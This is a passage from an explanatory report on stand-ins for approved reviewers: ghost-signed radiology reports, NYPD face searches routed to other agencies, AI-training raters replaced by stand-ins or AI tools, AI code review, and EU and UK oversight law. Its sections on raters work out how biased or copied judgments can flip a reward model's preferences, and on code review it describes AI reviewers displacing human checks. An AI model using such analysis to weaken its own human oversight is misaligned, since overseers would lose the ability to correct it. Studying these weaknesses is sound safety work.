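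Insiders also exposed The Radiology Group, another Atlanta company that read scans remotely. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company's American radiologist "rubber stamped" reports by contractors in India who were not allowed to practise medicine in the United States. A former director of operations and a former contract radiologist filed the original complaint in 2019, and the company later settled for $3.1 million. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that one radiologist issued more than 100,000 reports and often approved CT reports in under 30 seconds. It adds that the settlement did not resolve whether patients had been misdiagnosed.

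Sign-off times are easy to check because most software already records them. A run of 30-second approvals is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove ghosting. In Reddy's case, the person who typed up his dictation testified that she returned edited reports in large batches so that he could sign them one after another. A doctor who had already read the images could honestly sign those reports in seconds. An auditor would also need to know how long the doctor had each image open, and the dispute over RSI's log shows that this record must cover every place where the doctor works.

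### Face searches that moved to another office

In New York, police investigators had offices outside the usual chain of review run searches for them. The city's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD examined this after the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, complained that the police relied on other city agencies for searches that NYPD rules did not allow. According to Biometric Update, the inspectors found that the NYPD had largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology but had broken some of its own policies, and they made 17 recommendations.

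The NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy describes comparing a picture with a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. But between October 2023 and October 2025, the department logged 98 approved requests to search outside collections, all sent by its Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau to CBP, the federal border agency.

A former commander of the NYPD's Real Time Crime Center said in Police1's *Your agency has the technology. Can you explain how it's being used?* that any use of another database needed approval from the department's highest-ranking police executive and a note in the case file. The inspectors found that the approvals for the 98 requests did not follow the policy in force at the time. The records contained no refusals and little explanation of why anyone had approved the requests. A reader cannot tell from a list of approved requests whether officers asked only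 when they had a strong case or the approval was a formality.

The inspectors' report does not identify which CBP systems or photographs were involved, so it is unclear whether the people who compared the faces had suitable training. GAO had found that CBP did not know how many of its staff used face recognition services, which gives some reason to doubt that they did. An auditor would need CBP's records as well as the NYPD's to find out who compared the faces.

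The Fire Department official's Clearview AI search was harder to trace because a search in another agency's account may leave no entry in the police log. The case file might show a name with no matching police search. The inspectors recommended a formal authorization procedure and auditable records for all outside searches. With those in place, an investigator could still ask a friend to run a search, but an undocumented name in a case file would be much more suspicious.

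Inside the department, the ambiguous written rule may partly explain why about a third of the Intelligence Division's recorded searches had no supervisory review, since some officers may reasonably have thought they did not need a supervisor's approval. The inspectors recommended consistent approval of possible matches. If an entry records that there was no review, an auditor can at least go back to that search. But the wrong person could have reviewed some of the searches marked as reviewed, and an auditor could not tell from the mark alone. An auditor has no entry to check for the peer reviews that police units failed to document.

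The units kept separate records, which the inspectors said could lead to duplicate searches and conflicting results. The Legal Aid Society's complaint describes such a conflict. A detective investigating public lewdness sent a video to the Facial Identification Section, which found no match. A few hours later, she recorded that she was uploading a possible match from that section. The department's case management records showed that the match had come from the Special Activities Unit, part of the Intelligence Division. It led to the wrongful arrest of Trevis Williams. The complaint is one side's account, but anyone with access to both records could check it.

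Asking a second office after the first has said no weakens the review even if both offices are competent. Suppose each independently lets a false match through 30 percent of the time. If an investigator can use a match that either office provides, the chance that at least one of them passes a false match is

1 − 0.7² = 51%

The real figure would probably be lower, because both offices are likely to reject a poor lookalike, and a very good one may fool both. Requiring the second office to see the first office's answer would help, as would requiring someone to resolve the disagreement.

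The NYPD says it has since moved the Intelligence Division's searches into one centre and the requests into a central case management system. This should make conflicting results easier to find. A later reviewer must also be able to see what the first reviewer saw. Officials acknowledged that some former investigators in the Facial Identification Section had edited pictures extensively before searching, though they said current staff do not. A 2025 city law requires the police to keep both the original and the altered picture, record the changes and audit face recognition every year.

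### Why people go along with it

An organisation with one approved reviewer will need cover even if that reviewer is never ill. Someone who works five days a week and takes five weeks of holiday is at work on 235 days a year. If the system runs every day, that leaves 130 days without its reviewer. A manager can let the work pile up, ask head office for an exception or find someone to help. Asking head office draws attention to the shortage. If a helper logs in with the reviewer's password instead, the work gets done and the records still name the approved reviewer.

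Financial incentives can make a temporary arrangement permanent. Prosecutors said Reddy could hire assistants for a fraction of the cost of a radiologist. RSI paid its other radiologists by the volume and complexity of their work. Paying a reviewer for each item rewards signing quickly and gives the reviewer a reason to have someone cheaper do the review. An investigator who asks another office to run a search has a different motive, since a "no match" leaves the case without a suspect.

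The stand-in may have little choice if the boss asks, and may not think of it as deception. A colleague who has sat beside the reviewer for years may feel able to do the job, and could be right. The arrangement also becomes harder to stop over time, because anyone who reports it casts doubt on every earlier signature, perhaps including their own.

In an emergency, an unapproved colleague may still be better than no reviewer. The approved reviewer can recheck the night's cases in the morning if the colleague worked under their own name, but nobody will know which cases to recheck if the colleague used a borrowed password.

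## Raters and reviewers of AI outputs

AI companies use raters' judgments to train their models, so a stand-in for a rater can affect the answers a chatbot gives months later, whereas someone using a borrowed password in a hospital affects the scans they read that night.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

AI companies often get their raters from staffing firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, applicants start with a video interview conducted by an AI avatar, which assesses their answers and how they speak. Mercor claims to accept only 1 to 2 percent of applicants, but the interview tests them just once, before they start work.

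In a typical task, the rater reads a user's question and two answers, then picks the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The scores usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula closely related to the one that ranks chess players. If raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the difference between the two scores is

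r(A) − r(B) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. It is zero when raters are evenly split and 1.39 when 80 percent of them prefer A.

Someone other than the approved rater can enter at several points.

| Step | What the records show | How a substitute can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | An applicant passed the interview | Someone else sits the interview, or the applicant later passes on the account |
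| Rating | An account chose answer A | A stranger or an AI tool makes the choice |
| Second check | A reviewer accepted the rating | The reviewer also leaves the judgment to someone else or to an AI tool |
| Reward model | The model predicts most of the ratings | The substitutes' choices are already in the training data |

Each judgment a rater makes slightly affects a very large number of future answers. Unlike a police officer checking a face match, a rater usually can't stop a particular answer from reaching a user. The harm from substitutes therefore depends on how many raters are substitutes and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

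### Stand-ins who choose at random

Suppose a share s of the judgments comes from people who choose at random, perhaps because they don't understand the subject. They pick A half the time, so the observed preference for A is

p′ = (1 − s)p + s/2

If 80 percent of genuine raters prefer A and 30 percent of judgments are random, the observed preference for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The log-odds that the reward model learns fall from 1.39 to 0.90.

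Random choices weaken a preference without reversing it. Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − s)(p − ½), so A stays ahead as long as some of the judgments are genuine. Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones in absolute terms, as the next table shows for s = 0.3.

| Genuine preference for A | Log-odds | Observed preference for A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
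| 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84.3% | 1.68 |

The log-odds fall by about 30 percent in the first row and by more than 60 percent in the last. Even if every genuine rater preferred A, the observed preference could not exceed 85 percent (log-odds of 1.73). The reward model would therefore underestimate the difference between a good answer and a terrible one, such as medical advice that recommends a fatal dose.

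A company usually penalises the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, ideal training multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by exp{[r(A) − r(B)]/β}, where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, a score difference of 1.39 multiplies those odds by 4, and a difference of 0.90 multiplies them by about 2.4. The company could lower β to compensate for smaller score differences, but this would not restore the lost distinction between bad answers and terrible ones.

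Asking more people to judge each pair helps. If five genuine raters do so independently and each has an 80 percent chance of choosing A, the majority chooses A 94 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the judgments are random, that falls to 85 percent, but a company can raise it again by adding raters.

### Stand-ins who prefer the worse answer

More raters won't help if the stand-ins share a bias. People who don't know medicine might favour a long, confident answer, while doctors prefer a short one that is correct. If stand-ins choose the better answer with probability b, the observed preference becomes

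p′ = (1 − s)p + sb

Suppose genuine raters choose the better of two answers 60 percent of the time, and stand-ins choose it only 10 percent of the time. If stand-ins make 30 percent of the judgments, the better answer is chosen in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45, or 45 percent, of them. A reward model trained on these judgments would give the worse answer a higher score. Collecting ten times as many judgments from the same mixture of people would make the company more certain of the wrong result.

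When b is below one half, the preference reverses once the share of stand-ins exceeds

s = (p − ½) / (p − b)

In this example, that happens at 20 percent. If 80 percent of genuine raters preferred the better answer, it would take 43 percent. Questions on which experts only slightly favour one answer are therefore the easiest to get wrong. If the bias affects only one subject, a company that looks at its overall results could easily miss it.

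### When several raters use the same AI tool

A common safeguard is to give the same task to several raters, take the majority's choice and remove raters who often disagree with the others. This works well if raters make their mistakes independently. Their mistakes may not be independent if they use the same AI tool, because people who ask it the same question tend to get the same wrong answer.

Suppose two of five raters do their own work and are each right 80 percent of the time. The other three copy the same tool, which is right 70 percent of the time and gives all of them the same answer. The copiers always form a majority, so the majority answer is right only 70 percent of the time, less often than either of the raters who did their own work.

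Screening raters by their agreement scores would make things worse. If the careful raters' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's, a firm that removed the raters with the lowest agreement would dismiss the two careful ones. Each of them agrees with the other four raters 63.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 81 percent for each rater who copies the tool.

Software that detects AI-written text is little use for catching raters who copy an AI tool's answers, because a rater who only clicks on an answer hasn't written anything. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different check. The company gives the rating questions to an AI tool and groups them by the tool's answer. Within each group, it measures how often two raters agree on the same question, then subtracts how often their answers match on two different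 questions. Raters who only copy the tool match about equally often in both cases, so they score close to zero. Raters who do the work agree more often on the same question, because they notice things that the tool's answer doesn't reflect.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions behind this method on two sets of subjective labels and five LLMs, then simulated cheating raters. The method was robust against raters who copied the tool's answers or answered at random. It is less reliable against raters who mix their own opinions with the tool's, and catching them may require many questions with known answers. The company also has to guess which tool its raters use, since a different one may make different mistakes.

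Raters can come to agree with an AI without breaking any rules. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, for example by marking those that expressed vaccine hesitancy. Some people worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by an LLM. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers graded LLMs against these labels, the models scored higher.

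A company that shows its raters AI suggestions could therefore record an improvement in its model that never happened. The raters might not notice either. In the main experiment, people who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for people who didn't, though an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain the difference. Both groups failed basic comprehension checks at similar rates, so the checks would not have revealed the shift.

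### OpenAI's contractors

Some people hired by staffing firms to improve OpenAI's models have lost that work because they used AI to do it. Cox (2026) reported this in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media that drew on interviews with three contractors and internal documents. Two of the three said people had been dismissed for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

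Secretly using an AI tool has much the same effect as using an informal stand-in, since in both cases the contractor on record did not make the judgment.

It is unclear how common this is. One contractor said they saw people using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but this is one person's impression. According to an internal document, some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even a hundred dismissals could be less than 1 percent of a project's workforce. Dismissals also don't include people who weren't caught.

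Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting such use and immediately removes anyone it confirms used AI for a task. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the original report.

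Other contractors review the raters' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or AI tools of their own, including Grammarly. They are also forbidden to tell a rater why they suspect AI, since that would make AI use easier to hide. This secrecy also makes it hard for an honest rater with a repetitive style to answer the accusation.

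A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and sometimes chose at random. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

The formula for biased stand-ins suggests that one biased rater has little effect on a large project. If one rater in 300 always picks the worse answer and does an average amount of work, a true preference of 60 percent for the better answer is measured as 59.8 percent. But if that person is one of four specialists on a subject, the measured preference falls to 45 percent and the result reverses.

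### Measurements of AI use

The best measurements of AI use come from websites where researchers pay people to do small tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on one such site, Amazon Mechanical Turk, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on human and ChatGPT summaries, then checked its results against records of what the workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used an LLM for 33 to 46 percent of the 46 summaries.

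Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a site intended for research, and estimated that 33 to 35 percent used an LLM. They then tried to discourage LLM use among another 720 workers. Asking people directly not to use an LLM and showing them the abstract as an image to prevent copying reduced estimated use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. A stricter test, based on impossibly fast work and text left over from the ChatGPT website, caught 31 people, of whom only 11 admitted using an LLM.

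Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on both sites about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They mainly looked for people who had copied the survey's questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, but also counted anyone who admitted using AI.

| Date | Site | Task | Sample | Estimated AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | MTurk | Summaries | 46 summaries | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
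| July 2023 | Prolific | Summaries | 168 people | 33–35% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey | 50 people | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk | Five-minute survey | 49 people | 83.7% | Xu and Malkin |

The table suggests that where an organisation recruits can matter a great deal. It doesn't show a trend over time, because the tasks and detection methods changed along with the dates. Reputation scores were no protection in the later study, which admitted only people with approval rates above 98 percent on either site. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from an LLM, so the large gap between the sites may partly reflect other kinds of careless work.

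Their results also cast doubt on fast completion as a sign of AI use. Suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes to finish the survey, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two human judges who read the answers did better, since 80 percent of the people they suspected had also been flagged by the other checks. However, they accepted 11 people whom those checks had flagged.

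Making AI harder to use may only change the kind of bad work a company receives. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of participants may still have used an LLM. They also found that 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. If raters reacted similarly, a company might replace some judgments copied from AI with random ones. That would improve the ratings if the AI tool had a harmful bias, but worsen them if it was usually right.

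None of these studies asked people to choose between two chatbot answers. Writing a summary takes much longer than clicking on an answer, so raters may have less reason to use AI. But the answers may be long and technical, and an AI tool can read them in seconds.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had run studies that collected written answers, 44 had seen answers that they attributed to an LLM. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting such answers. Six of the 44 said they had kept suspected LLM answers in their data without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

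Letting raters use AI might improve some of their work. In the Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues found that suspected LLM summaries kept 40.1 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31.2 percent for human summaries. AI might also help a rater check a date in an answer. But the suspected LLM summaries were much more similar to one another, and a company that wants an LLM's opinion can ask the LLM instead of paying a person to pass it on. If raters do use AI, the company at least needs to know which judgments it influenced.

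### Accounts and workforces that change hands

Raters can also rent out or sell their accounts. The account keeps the original owner's interview result and approval score, so the new user can do work they might never have qualified for. The change may be hard to notice if the new user does the same tasks at a similar speed.

Shared internet addresses are one possible sign that accounts have changed hands. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8 percent of their baseline participants on MTurk came from closely related addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. One person or group running several accounts would produce that pattern, but unrelated people using the same service to hide their location could too. Shared addresses are therefore a reason to check identities, but they don't prove that accounts changed hands.

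Companies also replace raters openly. In March 2023, the outsourcing firm Invisible Technologies laid off dozens of contractors who were training the model behind ChatGPT, according to Business Insider's *An outsourcing firm cut dozens of contractors* (2023). Raters at xAI and at a contractor for Google lost their jobs in 2025. After a dismissal, the company may bring in specialists, give the work to software or stop collecting that kind of rating, so less qualified people don't necessarily take over.

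Some replacements may be better than the people they replace. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI had increasingly turned from Scale AI to other suppliers such as Mercor, which focuses on finding experts. Scale itself had gradually moved from basic labelling towards work by better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees. A nurse who replaces a general rater on medical questions should catch more dangerous mistakes, though a degree doesn't show that the nurse is good at comparing chatbot answers.

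Rapid expansion can cause trouble even if nobody leaves. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, whom it called Victoria, who rated answers for a leading AI company. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and the project's workforce tripled. If the additional people were all new to the project, they made up two-thirds of its raters, compared with the 20 percent who were still learning in the earlier example of ordinary turnover. Victoria said that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. Without those answers, newcomers could easily adopt different standards from existing raters or ask an AI tool what to do.

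### Effects on released models

None of these studies or news reports links substitute raters to a measured fault in a released model. Cox raises the possibility of model collapse, in which models get worse after training on AI-generated text, but International Business Times notes that the report does not prove this has happened at OpenAI. The theory applies most directly when a contractor submits an AI-written answer for the chatbot to imitate. When a contractor lets an AI choose between two answers, the more immediate danger is that the reward model learns that AI's preferences.

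A company could investigate the effect of substitute raters using its own data. It knows which accounts it removed, so it could train one reward model with their ratings and another without them, then compare both with the judgments of experts it has supervised closely. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because both sets would still include ratings from undetected substitutes. If there was a difference, the company would still need to train a chatbot with each one to find out whether users would notice.

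### Code review

Software developers also review AI outputs, and at one company their role changed as AI wrote more of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally checks before it takes effect.

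By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company mainly used AI reviewers to make up the difference.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
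| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

In this case, software replaced human reviewers, rather than unqualified reviewers replacing qualified ones. Many pull requests received both human and automated review, but 32 percent had no human review and only about 16 percent had no automated review, so at least about 16 percent had only an automated review.

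Human reviews also appeared to become less thorough. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It would be surprising if almost none of the additional pull requests needed comment, though this doesn't prove that reviewers stopped checking them.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers often undo a faulty change, and the share of pull requests that did this fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored change than to open a new feature. These results are encouraging, but they cover only faults that somebody noticed and acted on during the study. They leave out other defects, service failures and hard-to-maintain code. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

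An AI reviewer may overlook the same kinds of faults as the AI that wrote the code, just as raters who use the same tool share its mistakes. He and colleagues did not measure how many planted faults the automated reviewers caught, or compare those reviewers with the humans they partly replaced.

Human review has changed less uniformly in public AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traceable AI use, roughly the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for much of it. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators,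 the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to less than 30 percent.

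## Legal rules on who may oversee an automated system

Laws restrict who may serve as an overseer in two main ways. Some list the qualities an overseer must have and let the organisation choose people who have them. Others require each overseer to hold a personal licence.

One case can test both approaches. A bank uses AI to score loan applications, and a trained employee checks the scores before the bank decides. The employee resigns and leaves on a Friday. On Monday, a colleague with no training on the system signs the decisions because applicants are waiting.

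### Competence, training, authority and support

The EU AI Act sets extra rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that assesses people's creditworthiness. Under paragraph 2 of *Article 26*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, deployers of these systems, such as banks, must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

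The paragraph doesn't specify how much training is necessary or who should judge competence. The bank could argue that a colleague who approved loans by hand for ten years is competent. But the colleague has had no training on this system, so the bank would have a harder time arguing that the training requirement is met. The Act lists training separately from competence, so general skill is probably not enough.

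Paragraph 3 of Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the system's provider has indicated. The bank can therefore let each branch choose its reviewers, and the article doesn't require it to appoint a deputy or tell a regulator when a reviewer leaves. But paragraph 2 still applies, so a branch has to choose someone who qualifies. If the colleague stepped in on Monday without asking anyone, the bank would probably still be in breach, because it would be using the system without having assigned a qualified person.

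Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, and override or stop it when necessary. They should also remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias. Awareness is a low standard, since a reviewer who understands automation bias can still accept a wrong score.

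The resignation probably doesn't put the provider in breach, since the system's controls and manual haven't changed. Recital 73 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) suggests that the provider's measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. But recitals explain a law and don't create duties themselves, and a provider may never learn that a customer has changed its reviewer.

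### Two people for one identification

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using face recognition to identify people at a distance. Under paragraph 5 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If a trained reviewer confirms 30 percent of false matches, an untrained one confirms 50 percent, and they judge independently, the chance that both confirm a false match is 15 percent, the product of their rates.

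| Reviewers | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|
| Two trained people | 9% |
| One trained and one untrained person | 15% |
| Two untrained people | 25% |
| A trained person and someone who copies the answer | 30% |

In this example, two untrained people who judge independently let through fewer false matches than one trained person working alone. A second reviewer who copies the first catches no more false matches, whatever their training. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows the other's answer. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but doesn't explicitly bar the second person from seeing the first answer. The rule also leaves more true matches unconfirmed. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 percent of true matches, the pair will fail to confirm 19 percent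 of them.

If an untrained colleague replaces one of the two trained reviewers, the deployer can't lawfully act on the matches the pair confirms. An inspector has a reasonable chance of noticing, because Article 12 requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each result. The inspector could compare those names with training records, although the comparison would be misleading if someone had logged in with another person's password.

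Police forces may not have to follow the two-person rule. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country that used the exemption could let one officer confirm a match, though Article 26(2) would still require that officer to have the necessary training.

For later searches of recorded images, Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act also prohibits police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. Police must document each use in the case file and send regulators annual reports. These records would help an inspector find the searches, but Article 26(10) doesn't require evidence of the reviewer's training.

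### Postponed duties and weaker rules on AI literacy

In October 2026, the bank would not be in breach of Article 26, because the article doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. If the bank's reviewer left on 3 December 2027 and the colleague signed in their place the following Monday, the bank could be in breach.

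Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, this exemption covers a whole type and model. A bank could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 and never have to meet Article 26(2), if the same model was first sold before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly. But public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system stays the same.

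Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the amendment weakened it. Deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The bank could probably comply by running general AI courses, even if Monday's reviewer had never attended one.

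Lawmakers weakened the duty on the grounds that the stricter version didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That objection is fair for a business such as a bakery, which would have had to train everyone who uses a chatbot. The new wording is less damaging for high-risk systems because Article 26(2) keeps its separate training requirement. However, that requirement isn't in force yet, so only the weaker duty will apply until at least December 2027.

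The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products, including those in Article 14, if product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission can't use this power to limit Article 26, so a hospital would keep its duty to assign qualified overseers. The Commission must now issue guidelines on how to apply Article 26. These could explain what counts as the necessary training, which would make Monday's case easier to judge.

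### Finding and punishing a breach

The bank's manager and the colleague would know what happened on Monday. A regulator might find out during an inspection, since deployers have to cooperate with the authorities and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. But if an authority receives a complaint in August about a decision made in January, the bank may already have lawfully deleted the log.

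According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, rejected applicants can complain to a market surveillance authority and ask for an explanation of the decision. The explanation covers the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision, so an applicant might learn that their income was too low but not that the reviewer was untrained.

In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma reports that companies often present an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Sharma recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, when they should intervene and to whom they report problems. Sharma is a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations, so this is an opinion rather than a survey finding. But the recommendation fits the test case well, because the bank's chart could look the same on Monday as on Friday even if its reviewers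 had been replaced.

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 as €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the July amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore risk at most €3 million. Regulators must also consider how serious a breach was, so using the wrong reviewer for a single day would probably lead to a fine far below the maximum. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a welfare office could face no fine.

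### Human intervention under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to the bank. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

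A decision can still count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The resignation could therefore change the legal status of the bank's decisions. Article 22 may not apply if Monday's colleague, though untrained, studies each application and makes a real decision. If the colleague approves whatever the software recommends, the decisions are probably solely automated, and the bank would need one of the exceptions and its safeguards. The maximum fine for a breach is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

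Britain has relaxed its version of these rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations can now make most significant decisions this way, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

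Under guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO also expects reviewers to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. A British bank could therefore break the rules by accident. If an untrained employee takes over as reviewer and approves everything, the safeguards for automated decisions could become mandatory, but the bank may not tell applicants about them because it still believes that a person makes its decisions.

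The 2025 EDPS paper is not a law and expressly offers no legal interpretation. It defines the human operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, so an untrained substitute wouldn't qualify. It also describes the content of training more specifically than Article 26. It recommends that operators learn how the system works, see examples of its failures, practise the available procedures and know whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm. A regulator could use this list to judge whether training was adequate, but an organisation can't be fined for ignoring it.

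| Rule | Is Monday's signature a breach? | Who might find out | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Probably, once it applies | An authority that checks training records | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Probably not, if the bank supports AI literacy in general | An authority that reviews the bank's measures | Depends on national law |
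| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Only if the colleague doesn't really decide and the bank lacks an exception or safeguards | An applicant or data protection authority | €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Only if the colleague doesn't really decide and the bank breaks the limits or omits the safeguards | An applicant or the ICO | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| EDPS paper | No, but the colleague isn't a proper overseer | An external auditor | None |

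### Licences for nuclear reactor operators

In the United States, Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations requires every operator in a nuclear plant's control room to hold a personal licence, so a plant can't fill a vacancy with an untrained or unvetted person. Operators monitor the reactor and its automatic systems and intervene when necessary. Applicants must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test. Senior operators, who direct the others, need a separate licence.

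The licence covers only the facility named on it. It lasts six years but expires earlier if the holder stops working for that plant's owner. An unlicensed colleague could take over a departing operator's controls only as a trainee under a licensed operator's direction.

Minimum crew rules make it hard for a nuclear plant to ignore a missing operator. A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a licensed person must be at the controls. After an unexpected absence, plants' technical specifications typically let a crew stay below the minimum for up to two hours, provided that the plant immediately tries to restore it. An office whose reviewer post has been vacant for two months has no comparable deadline for filling it.

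Operators must also follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of up to two years, with an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each cycle. To keep a licence active, they must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who works fewer must complete at least 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning to normal duties. The AI Act has no such rule, so someone who trained as a reviewer in 2027 and didn't use the system until 2030 might still appear on a list of trained staff.

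Separate rules deal with vetting. Before giving someone unescorted access, a plant verifies their identity, checks their employment, credit and criminal history, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying changes in behaviour, and staff take random drug and alcohol tests.

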